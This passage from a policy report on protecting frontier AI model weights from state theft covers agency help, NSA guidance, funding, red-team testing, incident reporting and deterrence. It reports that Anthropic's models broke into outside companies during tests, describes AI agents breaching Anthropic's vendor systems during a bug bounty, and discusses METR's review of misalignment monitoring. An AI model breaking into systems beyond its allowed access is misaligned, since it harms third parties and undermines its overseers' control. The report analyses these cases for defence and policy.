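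The Laboratory for AI Security Research studies both threats to AI systems and threats from them, so its £8.22 million doesn't fall under a single purpose. The EU's AI Office enforces rules, while institutes in Japan and South Korea work on testing and safety. A legislator in any of these places could ask for the missing figure, which is how much the government spent last year on helping AI developers keep out foreign intelligence services.

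### What an agency can do for a developer

Government help is most valuable where it draws on secrets or legal powers that a company lacks, such as the power to intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. A company can buy good firewalls and hire good security staff itself.

A developer might learn from a threat briefing that a particular group has started to study its employees, or that equipment in its data centres has a flaw that attackers already use. The most useful details are often classified, so somebody at the company needs a security clearance to hear them. Nevo wants the government to speed up clearances for key staff and to issue regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems.

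A cleared security chief may learn that an intruder is using a certain cloud account but be unable to tell an uncleared engineer why the company has to block it. Agencies can often avoid this problem by removing the source of the information and sharing only what the engineer needs, such as the address of the intruder's server.

When one company reports an attack, CISA and the FBI can warn the attackers' other possible targets. The September advisory on distillation was a public warning of this kind. It was free to read, but it came months after Anthropic had published its own account of the campaigns.

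Agencies can also advise on vetting, and since June's presidential memorandum they may help willing companies carry it out. After an intrusion, they can compare the attacker's methods with those in other cases and look for victims who don't yet know they were attacked. Nevo adds two kinds of help that companies rarely discuss in public: a clear way for employees to contact an agency if someone threatens them, and possible protection for the few people who could undermine a system's security on their own.

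The government could provide some help with little new spending. It has technology that makes equipment hard to tamper with, but has been reluctant to share it. Nevo suggests licensing or releasing some of it to chip designers. Adversaries might then also learn how it works, so officials would have to decide whether protecting AI chips was worth exposing a technique that also protects weapons.

An official who wants to know whether these services are substantial should ask how many developers received a briefing last year, how many of their employees hold clearances, and how many days passed between an agency learning of a threat to a developer and the developer hearing about it. Yearly figures would be far more useful than announcements of new centres, and an agency could publish them without naming any company.

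### The NSA playbook

In November 2025 Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed that the NSA write a security playbook for AI. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025) lists the playbook's intended topics, including protecting model weights, insider threats, network access control and counterintelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* adds that the NSA would have had to interview experts and visit facilities.

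A looser version became law a month later as section 6601 of the US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) keeps the main aim but drops several details.

| | Bill | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage | Guidance against theft, with attention to sabotage |
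| Measures named | Protecting weights, limiting insider threats, controlling network access | None as specific |
| Work with outsiders | Required | Optional |
| Deadline | Report to Congress within 180 days, another a year later | None |
| Public version | Required for both reports | NSA may keep the guidance classified |

The law still requires the NSA to do useful work. The agency must identify which parts of AI development, including training methods and weights, would help an adversary most if stolen, and set out ways to detect and recover from an attack. If it works with companies or researchers, it may provide them with computing resources.

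The first report would have been due on 16 June 2026 if Congress had kept the bill's timetable. By early December the NSA did not appear to have published any guidance under section 6601. It may have given a classified version to some developers, which would be legal and perhaps quite helpful to them. But a start-up without security-cleared staff couldn't use that version, and auditors outside the intelligence community couldn't check a company's defences against it.

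Secrecy makes sense for guidance that reveals what the NSA knows about Chinese or Russian methods, but less so for advice RAND has already published, such as requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights. The NSA could publish the general advice and put the evidence behind it in a secret annex. Congress could bring this about at almost no cost by restoring the deadline and the public version.

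### The information-sharing law

When a company warns its competitors about an attack, customers might sue over the data it shared, and regulators might see the contact as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is not the law that created the agency CISA) reduces these risks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act gives companies an antitrust exemption, keeps commercial information confidential when they share it with the government, and preserves the legal privilege of their communications with lawyers.

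Wiley Rein, a law firm with clients in industry, says the law strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders, and the information reached 80 other countries where the group had also targeted networks. It's hard to know how much of this would have happened without the law, but company lawyers are more likely to approve a quick warning when a statute clearly permits it.

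The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A developer could therefore be more confident that the law covers sharing the address of a hacked server than sharing a list of customers it suspects of distillation. The case for coverage would be stronger if those customers had opened accounts with stolen credit cards, but Congress could remove the doubt by saying how the law applies to distillation.

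Congress first has to keep the law in force. It expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed again early in 2026. In February Congress extended it retroactively until the end of September, and a stopgap later extended it until 11 December 2026. A company deciding during a lapse whether to share a warning couldn't have known that Congress would protect it retroactively.

Most of Congress seems to want a long extension. The House's version of the annual defence bill would keep the law until 2035, update it for AI, and require the government to be able to share warnings in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations wrote to support this in November. But the Senate had not yet begun to debate its own defence bill, after a vote to start failed in July for reasons unrelated to information sharing.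 Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a long extension because he wants changes to protect free speech.

The business groups say that Gold Eagle also depends on the law's protections. A lapse would therefore disrupt a new programme that Congress has every opportunity to protect, and it would save the Treasury no money.

### The House Intelligence hearing

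On 21 July 2026, four former officials told the House Intelligence Committee how spying had changed since the attacks of September 2001. They argued that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier developers as well as government agencies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001 from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI itself to help detect human spies. Seth Jones of CSIS said many US states were poorly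 equipped to follow Chinese spying.

These are informed opinions from former officials who served under presidents of both parties, but some of what they criticised may have changed since they left. Defense One's account includes no figures for how many counterintelligence officers work on AI or how many are needed, so a committee setting next year's budget would have to get those from the agencies.

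Recent executive orders on quantum computing told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to do more to protect American quantum research from foreign spies. Defense One points out that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect AI but has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework. The classified annex to June's memorandum might contain something similar, but the public can't check.

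A developer that suspects an employee of working for a foreign government could now reasonably call the FBI, CISA or the NSA, and each might assume that another had the case. Although a framework would not catch spies by itself, it could name one agency for developers to call, give that agency staff and a budget, and make one official answer to Congress for the result.

### How the sums compare with the cost of SL5

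Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the low end is $20 billion, CISA's entire 2026 budget would cover 13% of it, and CAISI's annual budget would cover 0.05%.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, to come from a separate package that Congress has not passed. That is more than twice the $20 billion for SL5, so the American government could afford SL5 if it wanted to, but the money it is requesting is mainly for using AI.

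This comparison has serious weaknesses. It leaves out classified spending, which may be the largest part of what the government does for developers. It also compares agencies' yearly budgets with the one-off cost of buildings that would last for years. Nevo gives no breakdown, so nobody can check whether $20 billion is a sensible low end.

The biggest problem is that the $20 billion probably includes chips, power, cooling and other things any data centre needs. The extra cost of security is a fairer figure. If security added 10% to the price of an ordinary centre (an invented figure), a secure centre costing $20 billion would include about $1.8 billion for security. That is 70% of CISA's yearly budget, a large sum but one a government could plan for. The SL5 Task Force's mock data centres should eventually provide a real percentage, and legislators should ask for it before they accept or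 reject a figure in the tens of billions.

If the Pentagon is going to build AI data centres, the calculation also suggests that a cheaper way to start would be to design one to SL5 from the beginning and let developers use part of it for their most sensitive models.

### Who should pay

AI developers are commercial companies that hope to make large profits from their models and already invest billions in training them, so it seems odd to ask taxpayers to pay for their security. If the government covered the full cost, a company would also have less reason to be careful, because it would keep the profits from moving quickly while the public paid to protect it.

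The case for public money starts from Nevo's point that companies spend too little on preventing theft because they bear only part of the harm. That is only a reason to make developers spend more, which a law requiring better security would do without a subsidy.

Air travel is a useful precedent. Passengers pay part of the cost of airport screening through a security fee, although a hijacking can also kill people who don't fly. The administration's 2027 budget assumes $4.65 billion from this fee, according to the Congressional Research Service, but $1.68 billion of that depends on Congress no longer using part of the fee to reduce the deficit. A fee on AI developers would need a firmer rule that the money be spent on protecting them.

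The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan already includes a modest version of industry funding. It would let CAISI charge fees to large developers and the organisations that audit them, on top of its $100 million a year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If six large developers split a further $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. They could afford that, since it is roughly a fifth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

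Threat briefings and help after an attack should be free to the company that receives them, and funded by general taxes or by a levy that doesn't depend on who asks for help. A developer that expected a bill for reporting an intruder might deal with the problem alone, and the next victim would get no warning. An agency that lived on developers' fees might also hesitate to criticise them.

Developers and the government could sensibly divide responsibility for the defences themselves according to whom they are meant to stop. Keeping out criminals and dishonest employees is an ordinary cost of business, and a developer that can't afford it shouldn't be training frontier models. Background checks against intelligence files and warnings from intercepted messages have to come from the government. It is harder to decide who should pay for expensive measures against states, such as shielded buildings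 and specially designed chips, because a company might never buy them for its own sake.

The government could pay part of the extra cost there and get something in return. It could own the building, as Nevo proposes, or reserve space in it for a model that suddenly turns out to be dangerous. It could also hold back most of the money until an outside team has tried and failed to steal a dummy set of weights. Developers would have a strong incentive to claim that improvements they had already planned were for the public's benefit, so officials would need to know what each company already spends on security. The draft bill would order the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on whether existing protection for model weights is sufficient. Congress could also ask it to find out who is paying for that protection.

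## Testing the defences and responding to a theft

An outsider can judge an AI developer's security by reading its documents, auditing it against a standard, paying people to attack it, or studying its real security failures. These methods can find weaknesses, but none can prove that a state attacker would fail.

A document review is the cheapest way to test the defences. The reviewer reads the developer's policies, network plans and risk reports, and interviews staff. The review can expose a missing defence. For example, if the policies don't cover screening job applicants, a foreign intelligence service could probably get someone hired. But the reviewer learns only how the defences are supposed to work.

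An auditor checks logs and other records to see whether the developer does what a written standard requires. But a developer can pass an audit and still be an easy target for a state if the standard was designed with criminals in mind.

Hired attackers, often called a red team, test the defences by trying to break in. A successful break-in proves that a way in existed, but a failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a team makes 20 independent attempts to copy a dummy weights file and the developer stops them all. A developer with only an 86% chance of stopping each attempt would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A state that made ten similar attempts against that developer would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

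Red teams are also tiny compared with state operations. Five people working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while the 100 people in RAND's ordinary state operation put in 5,200 in a year. A red team also can't legally bribe an engineer, threaten someone's family or alter chips on their way from the factory. Developers can partly make up for this by giving the team an employee's login and badge to test how much damage a recruited employee could do.

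Real incidents show what attackers did, but only if the developer noticed, and the developer usually chooses what to reveal. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies during tests. House members complained in a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) that the company had not released the logs. Anthropic later attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the company had also sent Congress a letter that mainly blamed a misconfiguration, and then walked it back. A company can change its interpretation of an incident, so outsiders need the logs to form their own.

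### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral, only a few months old, broke into some of Anthropic's business systems. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government, and its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

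Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They gained access to transcripts of meetings, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's story.

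Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic also informed federal officials.

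Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both could be right, since a tester can look at very little data and still leave things out of its report.

Cathedral benefits from a dramatic finding, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. But Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI start-up Cognition, also studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software better.

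A senior Trump administration official said that if a new company could do this, "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". That conclusion is reasonable for office systems, but the test provides little evidence about the security of the weights, because the agents didn't reach them and it is unclear whether they tried.

The break-in is more worrying for Anthropic's methods, because researchers often explain them to each other in chat messages. The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum in 2023 found similar discussions.

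It is unclear how long Cathedral could have stayed if it had been a spy and never reported anything. Anthropic has not said publicly when its monitoring first flagged the agents or how much it missed. The success rate for this kind of attempt is also unknown, because people who join a bug bounty and find nothing have nothing to report. Cathedral may have been the first team to try this route, or many others may have tried it and failed.

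### What METR learned from the unredacted report

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own, and did not test defences against theft. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the part METR reviewed has less than a page on weight security. But the reviewers had read the internal version, so they could tell how much the public version left out.

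Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of that report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared in the internal version but not the public one also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

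Anyone who read only the public version could therefore have been too optimistic. The same could easily happen with weight security, where Anthropic reportedly blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls. Officials who can't see the caveats should assume the controls are weaker than they look.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but did neither. It agreed to better terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended heavily on it. Anthropic removed a lot, though readers could find out where the gaps were. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic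 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic has also agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, but he would still rather have the six than nobody. That seems to me the right standard for misalignment reviews. However, a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of the six, so Anthropic should vet and monitor them as carefully as its own staff.

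### Whether the new auditors will look at theft

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors are "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters, and the companies' internal controls should make sure that models don't get into other systems in unexpected ways. The published wording does not include security against theft in the auditors' job.

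The companies could extend their auditors' contracts to cover theft. They have also promised to announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December, and officials could ask them to include the security of model weights in it. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a stronger position. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor every year and give it access to the necessary records, staff and systems. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit would cover weight security, because the developer's framework has to cover it, but the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework.

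The U.S. House bill goes further for developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The licensed organisation judging their precautions would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't veto the report.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be more independent than an auditor the developer pays. The draft bill that would order it to study weight security isn't law, but a congressional committee could already request such a study. The GAO normally has a right to see federal agencies' records but not those of private companies, so unless Congress gave it access to the developers, its audit would mostly cover what the agencies do.

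### Who has to hear about a theft

Reporting rules differ on whether a developer must report a theft of model weights that causes no death or injury. California's SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that spies had stolen its model and used it to summarise intercepted messages. The FRONTIER Act uses the same term without that condition, so it would cover any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as well as copying or altering them.

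Another bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also covers attempts that had a credible chance of success. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in June.

| Rule | Status | Does a quiet theft of weights count? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Only if it results in death or injury | 15 days | State emergency office |
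| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The Commission's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes | 7 days | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders |

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Google, Meta and other companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company might decide that a theft was not material if it lost no customers as a result.

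The FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out training data and methods. It would not have covered Ding's uploads or Cathedral's access to Slack.

Moran's bill might have covered Cathedral's break-in. It includes dangerous events that ended for reasons other than the developer's own safeguards, such as an outsider choosing to stop. If Cathedral's agents could have gone on to reach the weights, Anthropic might have had to report the break-in. To encourage openness, the bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate or punish the company that sent it. Officials could still act to reduce a danger, but they couldn't fine a developer for carelessness unless they found the evidence elsewhere.

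The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly report to Congress from 2028, with anonymised information about the incidents that officials had reviewed.

For now, a legislator who wants such information can only ask for it. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer since, though they may have replied privately. As a member of the minority party, Khanna can't compel them to answer.

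A developer that reported 40 attempts might simply have better monitoring than one that reported none. Khanna could learn more by asking how far each intruder got, how long the developer took to notice, and how many months of logs it keeps.

### The first weeks after a theft

When a developer discovers that an intruder has copied an unreleased model out of its network, it should cut the connection immediately if data are still leaving. If the copying is over, it may be better to watch the intruder quietly for a few days, since closing one entrance would warn the intruder to use another. Meanwhile, staff need to save logs that would otherwise be deleted automatically and avoid discussing the case on systems the intruder may be reading.

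In the first days after a theft, the developer tells its board, its lawyers, the FBI and the cloud companies that host the model. If it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it must also send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the theft. The developer should also warn its rivals, because an intruder who got in through a shared supplier could use the same route to steal from them.

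Anthropic's response to the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 gives a rough idea of how long a response takes. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). This was easier to handle than a theft because the hackers were customers whose requests went through Anthropic's own systems. In December, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the campaign, Democratic senator Hassan and Republican senator Ernst urged the national cyber director to continue coordinating with Congress and other agencies (Hassan and Ernst, 2025).

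The developer can still limit the damage in the weeks after a theft by replacing passwords and keys, rebuilding the affected machines and moving the next model somewhere safer. It can also compare the weights in use with an offline copy to check whether the intruder altered them.

A developer whose model has been stolen has one advantage over the thief, because it knows exactly which model the thief has. It can use its own copy to search important software for flaws and get them fixed before the thief finds them, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Organisations that rely on the stolen model to check software should switch to a different one, because the thief can now search for inputs that fool the stolen model.

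A developer can't get stolen weights back. Police might seize a copy still on a rented server in a friendly country, but nobody could prove that it was the only one. Stolen conversations can't be recovered either, and engineers who have learned a stolen method won't forget it.

Attributing an attack can take much longer than containing it, because investigators have to combine technical traces with intelligence. They can sometimes identify a familiar attacker quickly. Microsoft named Midnight Blizzard a week after detecting the break-in of January 2024, but the American government took about four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds campaign. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* used the word "likely" for Anthropic's conclusion in 2025 that a state group was responsible. That level of confidence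 is enough for a company to warn others, but a prosecutor needs much stronger evidence.

### What governments can do to the thief

Criminal charges make evidence public and foreign travel risky for the accused, but most accused hackers stay in countries that won't extradite them. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine technology, is a rare exception. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

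Sanctions are faster than prosecution because they don't require a trial. They can hurt a company that needs foreign banks, but have little effect on an intelligence officer with no money abroad. Trade restrictions can deny a company the chips it would need to sell a stolen model to the public, but would do little to hinder an intelligence service. They can also provoke retaliation. In the summer of 2026 Beijing warned that it would answer American penalties on Chinese AI companies with its own, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

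Diplomacy has had one partial success. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in 2014, and threatened sanctions the next year. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese intrusions fell sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military at the time. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

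Other cases are less encouraging. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly over the SolarWinds hack. Two and a half years later, the Russian service behind SolarWinds got into Microsoft's email. After Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone networks, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company in January 2025. That November, the Daily Herald reported, the Federal Communications Commission voted to drop security standards it had imposed on phone companies because of the hack. The Financial Times then reported that officials had shelved further sanctions to protect a trade truce with China.

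The record suggests that punishment rarely deters a determined intelligence service for long, partly because the service expects to get away with the theft. Punishment may still have prevented some operations, since nobody can count the ones that a government considered and decided against. Suppose a developer notices one theft in three, and investigators identify the state responsible in half of those cases. The state then faces punishment one time in six, so to deter it, the harm from the punishment has to be more than six times the model's value to the state. Doubling the share of thefts that developers notice would deter a thief as much as doubling the punishment, and would also give victims more chances to limit the damage.

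Companies are easier to deter than intelligence services. A company that built a product on stolen weights would risk losing its chip supply and foreign customers, and would have to trust its engineers to keep the secret for years. Governments could announce in advance that they will punish any company that uses a stolen model, no matter who stole it. That might keep the model out of commercial products, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence service from using it in secret.
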